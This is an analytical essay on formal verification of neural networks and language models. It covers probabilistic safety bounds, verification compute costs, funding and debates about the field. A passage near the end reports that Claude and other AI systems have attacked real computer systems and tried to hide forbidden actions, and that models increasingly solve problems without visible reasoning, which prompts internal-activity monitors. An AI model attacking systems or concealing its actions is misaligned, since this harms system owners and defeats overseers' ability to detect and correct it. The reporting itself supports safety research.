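BEAVER's bounds are certain for the probabilities that the program receives, although Wadhwa and colleagues note that those probabilities vary slightly between runs. A user who accepts a small risk that the bounds are wrong can get them by sampling answers and counting violations. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934. The method assumes that the answers are independent, that the prompt and settings stay the same, and that one fixed oracle judges every answer, but it assumes nothing about how the model works.

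If none of n answers breaks the rule, the upper limit on the probability of a violation is:

1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence

At 95% confidence, 12 clean answers give an upper limit of about 26%, and 95 give about 4%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean answers.

By this formula, 73 sampled answers that all follow a rule are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that a model breaks it less than 10% of the time. At 32 tokens each, these answers take 2,336 forward passes, which is within BEAVER's budget of 2,500 per prompt. Identifying a risky prompt can take even fewer passes. If a model breaks the rule at most 10% of the time, the chance that seven or more of ten sampled answers break it is below 1 in 100,000.

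Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling verifier. But the sampling verifier also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could only add up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had seen. An ordinary statistical test would probably have settled most of the clear-cut prompts with a similar amount of computation, including refusals that BEAVER leaves undecided because their wording varies. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is certainty, which is of debatable value when the threshold is 10% and the oracle itself makes mistakes.

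Sampling is weakest on very rare violations, and the main contribution of Nazeri and colleagues is a method for these cases. They search the tree of possible answers for violations and add up the probabilities of those they find. To guide the search, they compare the model's internal values on examples of harmful and harmless answers, then explore partial answers whose values resemble the harmful ones. The total can't exceed the true probability of a violation, so it is a guaranteed lower bound even if the guidance is poor, though poor guidance makes the bound weaker.

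The paper lists three models, with 3, 8 and about 14 billion parameters, and tests single prompts with answers of up to 128 tokens. Several of the oracles were short lists of forbidden terms, so even an answer that named a term in a warning counted as a violation. With about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, ordinary sampling found no violations and gave upper limits on the probability of a violation between 4% and 28%. The guided search gave lower limits from zero to about 1.3 in a million. Each experiment took roughly an hour on one H100.

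A positive lower limit proves that the model can break the rule, which matters when a single bad answer would be serious. But the limits are far apart. For the 14-billion-parameter model at the standard sampling temperature, the probability of a violation is between about 3 in 100 trillion and 28%.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and gave it the same number of passes as BEAVER. Of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, their implementation certified 20 as risky and BEAVER certified 47. The 10% threshold favours BEAVER because BEAVER looks for the most probable answers. A violation with a probability of one in a million would stay in BEAVER's unsettled remainder.

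### Turning a transformer into an automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed converting a language model into a weighted automaton, which computer scientists already have methods for analyzing. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states. Each token moves weight from state to state, and the final weights give a number for the whole text, such as its probability.

The conversion first rewrites attention as a recurrent calculation with two running quantities, one for the weighted values and one for the total weight. It then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning and ending joined. If the table has a simple enough structure, a standard matrix method extracts an automaton that matches the model, exactly or approximately, on texts up to the chosen length.

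With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries even if each beginning and ending is a single token, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if each can be two tokens long.

The theory also covers only a single attention layer, not the other layers of a working language model. The recurrent calculation needs information about the last token from the start, so processing text from left to right would require a separate copy of the calculation for every possible last token. The published formula has an error in its final step, which divides by the total weight a second time. For two tokens with equal attention and values 1 and 3, the running calculation correctly gives their average, 2, but the extra division changes the result to 1. Removing that division fixes the error.

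The method Agarwal and colleagues propose is so far only theory about a simplified model, and they acknowledge that they haven't implemented it or evaluated it on real transformers. They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a given automaton, but the number of samples it requires grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

### One prompt compared with all prompts

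| Work | Largest model | Inputs covered | What the result guarantees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 9.4 million parameters plus embeddings; TinyBERT, 14.5 million in all | One text, with one word's embedding free to move a little | The label stays the same | Weights |
| Xie and Alanwar | Two recurrent layers of width 64 | One review with synonyms, after any number of copies of a given text | The label stays the same | Weights |
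| Newhouse and colleagues | 145 million parameters | All inputs within a size limit | The output changes by at most a set factor | Weights |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | One prompt at a time | Limits on the probability that a short answer obeys a checkable rule | Output probabilities |
| Nazeri and colleagues | About 14 billion parameters | One prompt at a time | Limits on the probability that an answer breaks a checkable rule | Samples and output probabilities |
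| Agarwal and colleagues | None tested | All texts up to a set length | An automaton approximates the output | Outputs on every text |

The 70-billion-parameter model tested with BEAVER is about 500 times as large as VGG16, but the results aren't directly comparable. Each VGG16 proof covers a continuous set of images, while each of BEAVER's bounds applies to a single prompt and may not hold if one word of it changes. With 32 toxicity prompts running at once, BEAVER finishes one every 4.2 seconds on average, so checking a million would take about seven weeks, and a million is a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

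To cover a whole set of prompts at once, a tool like BEAVER would need bounds on every next-token probability that hold for every prompt in the set, and it would have to compute them from the model's weights. The bounds would also have to be very tight, because their errors multiply across tokens. If each upper bound were 10% above the true probability, the upper bound for a 32-token answer could be about 21 times that answer's true probability.

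## What verification costs beside training

Training a large model takes months on thousands of graphics cards. A verifier in the annual competition usually gets a few minutes or less per problem. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds for each of 1,080 sentence-classification problems and 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 problem. One argument for more ambitious verification is that a company willing to spend months of computing to create a model should accept days or weeks of computing to prove something about it.

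The competition's time limits are short because of its budget, so they don't count against this argument. The organisers rent the machines, and Ladner and colleagues mention the high financial cost of running a growing number of tools and benchmarks. But some people who build verifiers object to long runs. The team behind CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, writes that spending several days on one problem is "often hard to justify, particularly in safety-critical scenarios". The team's own benchmark allows an average of 30 seconds per problem.

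The reference to safety is surprising, since three days on a machine that costs three dollars an hour comes to about $200, far less than an accident would cost. The objection is stronger if a developer needs thousands of proofs, or a new set for every version of the network.

### Counting in forward passes

Forward passes are a better unit than hours for comparing training with verification, because the two often run on different hardware. When a network trains on an example, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix once in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it needs two multiplications of the same size. One computes how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other computes how it depends on the layer's input, which the previous layer needs for its own update. Each example therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and training on T examples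 takes about 3T. An image used 90 times counts as 90 examples.

If a method needs k forward passes per certificate and a developer certifies m inputs, certification costs km passes. So:

cost of certification ÷ cost of training = km/(3T)

The network's size cancels out when verification is compared with training, because a forward pass that takes more compute increases the compute for both by the same factor. Sampling methods fit this pattern well. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to tighten a verifier's bounds, with a probabilistic guarantee. The method's running time is proportional to the number of samples times the number of multiplications in one forward pass, and one timing test used 350,000 samples.

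ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, and a typical training run goes through them 90 times. T is therefore about 115 million, and training takes about as much compute as 346 million forward passes. The table compares this with the compute needed for verification by randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies per image, and for verification of a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit.

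| Method | Passes per image | Images | Total passes | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, all validation images | 100,000 | 50,000 | 5 billion | 14 |
| Smoothing, a sample of images | 100,000 | 500 | 50 million | 0.14 |
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.00014 |

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 ImageNet photographs, so certification took much less compute than training. On the full validation set, it would have taken far more compute than training. Certifying the Lipschitz network takes so little compute because the work happens during training, and even there the extra work is modest. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight update, and each update follows a whole batch of images.

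The formula assumes ordinary training. Training against attacks takes more compute because each step of the attack adds roughly two passes. With a seven-step attack, each example takes about 17 passes instead of three, which would divide every ratio in the table by nearly six.

### When the number of passes grows

Model size cancels out only if k stays the same for larger networks, and for verifiers such as α,β-CROWN it doesn't. Computing linear bounds can take up to about one forward pass per neuron. At that rate, bounding VGG16 on a single photograph could take 4% as much compute as training it, so 25 photographs could take as much as the whole training run. These estimates are on the high side, but they leave out memory, which also grows with the network, and running the verifier for longer can't make up for a lack of it.

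Branching is worse, because it produces a search tree "of an exponentially increasing size" (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). The 346 million passes of ImageNet training are about 2²⁸. If each case took one pass and no cases were discarded early, that many passes would cover 28 levels of splitting on one photograph, and twice as many would cover 29.

Widening a network can make it much harder to verify, but doesn't always, as Konstantin Kaulen's tests of six image classifiers show. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN hit its 1,000-second limit on 6.6% of images with the standard network and 14.3% with a wider version. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it hit the limit on 1.3% of images at both widths, probably because that training keeps a network's bounds tighter.

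### Whether longer runs would help

The timeouts make it impossible to tell which of the two networks trained for 2/255 is more robust. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wider one 60.3%, but the images that timed out might also be robust. If all of them were, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.6% to the standard network's 72.6%.

Longer runs could settle this question, although some images would probably remain undecided. Verification timed out 2,091 times across the two networks. Raising the time limit tenfold would take up to 218 more days on one machine, or about $16,000 at three dollars an hour. That is trivial compared with the cost of training a large language model, but a university group might not have it.

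*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gave each software verifier 900 seconds per problem on neural-network code written in C. Correct verdicts arrived fairly evenly throughout that time, which suggests that a longer limit would have produced more. More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts. But almost a third came within the first few seconds because many verifiers rejected the problem, and more time would not have helped there. A better method can also help more than a longer run, as Clip-and-Verify did on the drone controllers.

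### Comparing machine-hours

The 2025 verification competition had 25 benchmarks with a limit of six hours each, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so each tool could use at most 150 machine-hours. In 2026 the limits for 30 benchmarks added up to 147.5 hours, which would cost about $440 at three dollars an hour.

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, who designed VGG16, reported in 2014 that training one of their networks took two to three weeks on a machine with four graphics cards. That is 336 to 504 hours, two to three times the competition's total for a tool. The VGG16 benchmark allows six hours for its 18 properties. The card that α,β-CROWN used is rated about six times as fast as one of the 2014 cards, so those six hours amount to about 2 or 3% of the computation used in training.

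The proofs took far less computation than training, but there were only 18 of them. At the same average time per proof, checking one property for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take 1.9 years on one machine, or roughly 50 to 75 times the computation of training. Some of the 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so proofs that allow every pixel to change could take longer.

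For large language models, the gap is far wider. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that training Meta's Llama 3 took about three months on up to 16,000 H100 graphics cards and cost about $100 million. That is up to 35 million card-hours, more than 200,000 times the 2026 competition's limit for one tool. They report that training DeepSeek-V3 took two months on 2,000 cards and cost about $6 million. Both models date from 2024, and the largest training runs since then have probably been bigger.

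However, these figures compare months of training for language models with competition problems that mostly concern networks thousands of times smaller. For small networks, verification already takes longer than training. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) checked 100 images on each of 79 digit and photo classifiers with up to eight verifiers. The study used about one year of graphics-card time and 16 years of processor time, or an average of 4.6 card-days and 74 processor-days per network. A small digit classifier typically trains in minutes. Researchers in this field therefore already accept that verifying a network can take much more computing than training it.

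The formula also gives a sense of what could be done with the compute used to train a language model. Training Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two of them in the forward pass, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

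If a developer used as much compute on BEAVER as on training the model, they could check about 190 million prompts, assuming 2,500 forward passes per prompt and 100 tokens per pass. That would be a very large test, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts users could write.

### One certificate per input

A developer trains a network once but has to compute a new certificate for every input. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, smoothing uses as much computation on 3,456 photographs as the whole ImageNet training run. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces that many in under two minutes. A Lipschitz network's certificates need no extra passes, because they use the scores that the network computes anyway, so it would take 133 days of continuous video to reach the same total.

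Long verification runs are easier to justify when one proof covers a whole region of meaningful inputs. A proof that an aircraft controller never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain set of situations applies to every flight that encounters one of them. The developer has to produce the proof only once per version of the controller, so even a week of computing could be reasonable.

### After retraining

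A proof about a network no longer applies once its weights change. Engineers try many versions during development and keep only a few, so verifying every version takes a lot of computation, much of it on networks they discard. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for good settings for training methods that make networks easier to verify. They call complete verification of every configuration "computationally infeasible", so they used quick, incomplete bounds to guide the search.

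An earlier search reportedly needed up to 250 evaluations. Kaulen's six classifiers averaged 499 timeouts per network, each lasting 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the timeouts alone for 250 networks would take about four years on one machine.

Part of an old proof may still be useful after retraining. Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class leads by at least 0.5 throughout a region, and retraining changes every score there by at most 0.1. The lead is still at least 0.3, because the correct score can fall by 0.1 while a rival's rises by 0.1. But the developer must also prove the 0.1 limit, which means verifying the difference between the old and new networks over the whole region. A verifier could instead start from the splits in its old proof. This would save some of the search, but the verifier would still have to compute new bounds for every case.

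Another option is to prove the property for a range of weights in advance. Tumlin and colleagues did this in an experiment for very small changes to a single layer, but ordinary retraining changes every layer, often by more.

After a network is retrained, smoothing requires collecting all the votes again. LipNeXt requires much less work because its sensitivity limit still holds and each image needs only one pass through the new network.

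### The work that people do

Even with faster machines, people have to decide what a network should be required to do. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an account of one verification project, reports that the developers had trouble finding suitable regions of inputs to specify. They also spent substantial effort installing tools with outdated dependencies and converting the network and data to formats that the tools accepted.

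Some of these difficulties may already be smaller. The same account describes max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window, as typically too complicated to verify. However, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which contains such layers. Standard file formats should also reduce the conversion work. Neither of these helps a developer specify which changes to a road scene the network must tolerate.

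For ordinary software, people also do much of the proving. *please measure verification burden* imagines a manager who guesses that a program written in two engineer-months will take two to three postdoc-years to prove correct, 12 to 18 times as long. The post calls such guesses unreliable and proposes having a fixed language model write the proofs and counting the tokens it uses. Neural network verifiers already search for proofs automatically, so most of the human work goes into the specification, and a count of forward passes or tokens would miss much of that work.

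### Proofs about the training run

Another kind of proof concerns how a company trained a model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that governments could use to check a company's claims about its data and computing. Before training, the company publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its dataset, starting weights and model design. It publishes more fingerprints at every training step, while a separate device records the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks steps to check. The company reruns those steps and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the fingerprints, so it doesn't have to reveal the model.

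The rerun must reproduce every number exactly, so the graphics cards have to add numbers in the same order each time. This slowed training of a seven-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2%. Fingerprinting would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%, for a total of about 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate for proofs of this kind was about 500,000 times the cost of training.

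Nobody has yet measured the total for a large model. The total excludes producing the proofs and applies to only one way of dividing a model among graphics cards. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, checks the plan for a training run. It proves that splitting the calculations across many cards gives the same mathematical result as the model's original definition. They applied it to the plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, about 3,000 and 5,000 times as many as VGG16 has. These proofs can catch expensive programming errors before training starts, but they don't depend on the weights that training produces. A company could follow a correct plan, prove that it used exactly the data it declared, and still end up with a model that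 gives dangerous answers.

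## Why little effort goes into verification, and whether it is too little

By every available count, few people build neural network verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list eight teams that entered the 2025 competition, one of which withdrew during the evaluation. The other seven named 23 people in total, including supervisors. Eight of the 23 worked on α,β-CROWN, two each on NeuralSAT and nnenum, and one on SobolBox. Six of the seven teams came from universities, one came from the French research institute CEA-List, and none came from a company.

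Eight teams also entered in 2024. At least a dozen tools competed in 2026, but that overstates how much the number of people involved grew, because Konstantin Kaulen built one as a simple baseline and an AI coding tool wrote another.

The annual contest for verifiers of ordinary software is much larger. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 61 verifiers for C programs and 11 for Java, 43 of them with active teams. The contest had 36,402 problems for C alone, about eleven times as many as the main track for neural networks. It also ran 16 validators for C, separate programs that check the evidence a verifier produces. The neural network competition has no equivalent yet. The software contest is eight years older, which explains some of the difference.

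Competition entries leave out a lot of relevant work. LipNeXt, BEAVER and the formal explainers were never entered, and their developers aren't among the 23.

The share of papers on formal explanation is also hard to measure. For *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. A paper on abductive explanations has to contain one, so at most about 68 of the 617 could be on that topic. But the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, and a 12% error rate could by itself produce a figure of 11%. The survey also didn't cover logic conferences, where work on formal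 explanation often appears.

### Public money

The clearest funding figure comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", which would let an AI system control something like a power grid only if its actions were proven safe under a mathematical model of the grid. It had a machine-learning track for training AI systems to do this work and another track for the proof tools.

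ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in 2025. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that the track's £18 million went to the proof tools instead. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. Ammann writes that the plan also changed because governments had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

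Spending on proof tools therefore went up, but it's hard to tell how much of it concerns neural networks. Ammann's plan includes networks that act as controllers, but its first applications are in cybersecurity. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools and still had some left for applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), from the same month, is a call for proposals for cybersecurity projects.

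Nobody appears to have published a total for the effort that goes into verification. Companies don't report how many employees work on it, and a professor on a competition team may spend only one afternoon a week on the tool. The field's boundary is also unclear. One survey counts training a network to have a small Lipschitz bound as verification, while another counts it as robust training. The available figures show that the field is small, but not whether it is growing faster or slower than AI research as a whole.

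### Doubts about scale

The most obvious reason to stay out of the field is the belief that its tools will never handle large models. Some people who believe this know formal methods well. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, for example, maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that can also run some formal checks on Python programs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and says even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle.

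One talk doesn't show how common the belief is, and there seems to be no survey of it. The belief does fit the competition results, where the largest network hasn't grown since 2022. If researchers avoid verification because they have read the results correctly, they aren't making a mistake.

Beliefs of this kind can also keep people from finding out that the beliefs are wrong. Before GPUPoly, programs for computing linear bounds ran out of memory on much smaller networks than it can handle. GPUPoly fixed this mostly by not storing zeros. People could not have learned from the earlier programs' failures how easily that limit could be raised.

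### Few specifications worth proving

A student who wants to verify something other than local robustness will find few specifications to work with. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wrote nine properties for it, and almost a decade later these are still the standard example of a specification an engineer would care about.

Cordeiro and colleagues blame part of the shortage on poor languages for writing specifications. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but stating it for a digit classifier takes about two thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the competition's format. When they wrote in January 2025, neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the network format, had a precisely defined meaning. ONNX's documentation described a convolution as an operator that takes an input and a filter "and computes the output".

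They also describe an "embedding gap". An engineer thinks about an aircraft that is directly ahead and closing, but the network receives five numbers, so somebody has to translate the engineer's description into ranges for those numbers. A verifier proves the property for the ranges but doesn't check the translation. Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, partly close this gap. Both let a user write a property once and attach it to a whole dataset, and Vehicle can pass a result about a network into a proof about the larger system around it.

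These are engineering problems, and more people could solve more of them. But a better specification language won't help a car maker who has no mathematical description of a pedestrian. Image and language models have few specifications mostly because the concepts involved haven't been defined mathematically, and it's unclear whether hiring more verification researchers would produce those definitions.

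### Benchmarks, computing and demand

The competition may steer people toward small networks. The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks, and a team has little reason to vote for a network that its tool can't load. In 2025, a benchmark needed votes from at least half of the teams to count in the regular track. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, was in the extended track that year, so it didn't get those votes.

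The argument that the rules force short runs is weaker. A benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, and the 2025 rules give six problems with one-hour limits as an acceptable choice. Tools also got no bonus for speed that year. Proposers mostly choose many short problems instead, perhaps because a few long ones would be a poor way to compare tools.

University groups have less computing power than AI companies. Every tool in the 2025 competition ran on one rented machine with at most 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, but that was the competition's limit and doesn't show what hardware the groups have. König's comparison of verifiers used a year of graphics-card time, and LipNeXt was trained on eight H100 cards. It is also unclear whether more machines would change much, since a thousand times as much hardware allows only about ten more splits.

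Certifiable image classifiers lose more than 30 points of accuracy on ImageNet, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. No such loss has appeared in the competition results for small controllers, so lost accuracy can't be why so few people verify those controllers.

Weak commercial demand is a plausible reason for the lack of effort, but the evidence is thin and indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only three wanted to comply with regulations, while 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model. If few users need an explanation that would satisfy a regulator, few will pay extra for one with a proof. But the survey didn't ask about verifiers, and a developer of aircraft software might answer differently. Ammann argues that a market would appear if the tools were better, and expects mature uses in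 energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

### Which explanations researchers cite

Marques-Silva instead complains that the field rewards work he considers refuted. His 2026 slides list four papers with "120,000+ citations". Three introduced popular explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features, and Anchors looks for sufficient features by sampling. The fourth argues for models simple enough to understand without such methods. He calls it a "myth" that LIME, SHAP or Anchors can provide rigorous explanations, and says that he and others have disproved the premises behind this kind of work.

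Citations are a poor measure of effort. A paper that criticises SHAP also cites it, and many papers that cite it only apply it in medicine or finance. But the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that popularity influences what people use. Asked why they had chosen a method, 18 of the 34 respondents mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 mentioned popularity, and 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Eight respondents had either not checked whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did.

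The same respondents were fairly satisfied. Fifteen found the explanations significantly helpful and another 11 moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the respondents may be mistaken, since some people in earlier studies liked explanations they had misunderstood. Still, a method that runs in seconds and helps someone find a mislabeled column of data deserves some of its citations. That user won't choose a formal explainer that needs an hour to return 450 pixels.

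Formal researchers can provide part of the remedy themselves. In his slides, Marques-Silva notes that "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" are names for the same object, and asks whether researchers should "stop splitting hairs" and try to influence machine learning. He is also trying to repair SHAP rather than just reject it, with a corrected version called nuSHAP.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put foundations ahead of new methods, which 77% of the papers in their survey proposed. This is only partly a call for formal methods. They ask for precise definitions and, where possible, proofs that a method has the property it claims. Abductive explanations fit this request well because they have an exact definition and a proven guarantee. They also ask for tests of whether explanations help people do a particular job, but only 11% of the papers included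 a study with users, and almost none of the experiments with formal explainers described so far would satisfy this request.

Their paper considers the objection that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found what worked before anyone could explain it. They reply that those engineers could see accuracy rising, whereas explainability has no clear signal of progress. Verification does have one, because researchers can count the properties a verifier settles within the time limit and compare the results from year to year. But they lack evidence that settling more of these properties makes any deployed system safer.

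### The case for more

People who want more verification usually argue from the speed of AI development. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while "our ability to verify whether that software is correct has not kept pace". She expects this gap to lead to security failures and to leave useful applications unused because nobody trusts them enough to adopt them. Cordeiro and colleagues complain more narrowly that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and treated support from programming languages as "secondary or unimportant".

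The competition's organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, call neural network verification an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". They don't describe their field as neglected, and their remark could equally be an argument that the problem is hard.

Ammann also has a technical reason to expect better returns in future. A neural certificate is a trained function whose existence implies that a system has some property. A Lyapunov function, for example, shows that a controller is stable. Finding a certificate is hard, but AI can do the searching, and checking it should take far less work. If so, developers could use a powerful AI system to find certificates without trusting it, because a small, separate program would reject any bad ones.

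However, checking a certificate isn't always quick. When the certificate is itself a neural network, the checker has to prove a statement about that network for every state in a region, which is ordinary neural network verification. The stability proofs for a simulated drone took about a day each with α,β-CROWN. Certificates replace an open-ended search with a definite verification problem, but the verifier can still only handle networks of limited size.

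### The case that the effort is about right

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of safety research, but he criticizes papers that promise too much. In his account, an engineer starts with properties that should always hold, writes a specification that ensures them, builds an implementation that follows the specification, and runs it in the real world. Something can go wrong at every step, and a proof usually covers only one.

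He first argues that there are too many weights to reason about. They are also floating-point numbers, and he thinks a proof that treats them as real numbers will reach conclusions that are "completely irrelevant". That claim is too strong, since a proof with a wide enough margin still holds after rounding. His point about size is better supported. The results for larger models since his talk either concern a property built into the design, as with LipNeXt, or cover one prompt at a time, as with BEAVER. Neither amounts to reasoning about the weights of an ordinary model with billions of parameters.

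The second argument applies even if the verifier is perfect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an influential proposal, combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

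Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect. An outside expert can read a written model of a power grid and notice that it ignores ice on the cables, but nobody can find such an omission by reading a billion weights. Ammann accepts that trust ends up concentrated in the specification and its assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme is meant to help people audit them. Engineers already have models of power grids and aircraft that are good enough to start from. But the world model for a public chatbot would have to include the people who use it, and in that case Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right.

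His most striking example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should make only DNA that has been proven safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds answers that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of human genetic material does. It would be feasible to require only a proof that the machine compares every order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences and refuses any match. But that proof would cover only a short program, and its value would depend on who wrote the list.

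### Proving the code instead

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk from 2025, MIT physicist Tegmark proposes that developers use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms, then deploy those algorithms as verified software instead of verifying and deploying the networks themselves. He argues that if an AI expert invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we'd ask for the method as code rather than put the expert at the controls.

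Tegmark calls the technique vericoding. A person writes a specification, and an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. The program and proof may be too long for anyone to read, but software can check the proof, which is far easier than finding it. Tegmark says a checker takes 300 lines of Python. In his group's tests, AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When the program already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

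The proof-writing half of this plan has since advanced a long way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

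The specifications came from these libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. The project turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error, and Claude proved the statement. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, compared with about 1,400 digits for the number of altered versions of a small photograph. So the proofs cover a far larger set of inputs than any robustness proof, and every user of the library wants the property they establish.

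This is possible because people wrote the libraries. A programmer builds a loop to do one job, and a proof can establish what stays true on every pass and reuse that fact for inputs of any length. A trained network rarely has parts with such clear jobs. The library proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V processors, so a version for another processor needs its own proof, and a library without memory errors can still compute the wrong answer.

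Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a related point about AI-written proofs in general. A proof establishes something about a specification and a model of the code, and an AI that writes all three can make the same mistake in each. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in claiming that experts are still needed, but their reasoning is sound.

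None of this shows that an AI can turn a network's knowledge into code, which is the other half of Tegmark's plan. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, but he gives no measurements. Nobody has yet written an ordinary program that recognises photographs as well as a network does, and Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary programs on such tasks. He also doubts that developers would build only tools. A user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and feeding the answer to a robot.

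Both favour verified software where it works. They disagree about how much of AI's usefulness such software can replace, and so about how much risk would remain in unverified networks. ARIA is already shifting its funding toward software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

### A company chooses nearer goals

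Anthropic made a comparable choice about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. Over the year before the update, it moved toward work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

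Lindsey gives urgent reasons. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading what they write. The team now concentrates on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, including some that translate it into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

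Neither team was trying to produce formal proofs, so these decisions weren't judgments against verification. They still matter to it, because compact proofs depend on a detailed account of how a network works, and two of the largest teams are now putting less effort into such accounts. The decisions also show that a lack of computing power isn't the only reason to give up on complete guarantees. Anthropic has plenty of computing power and still judged that partial tools would help more and sooner.

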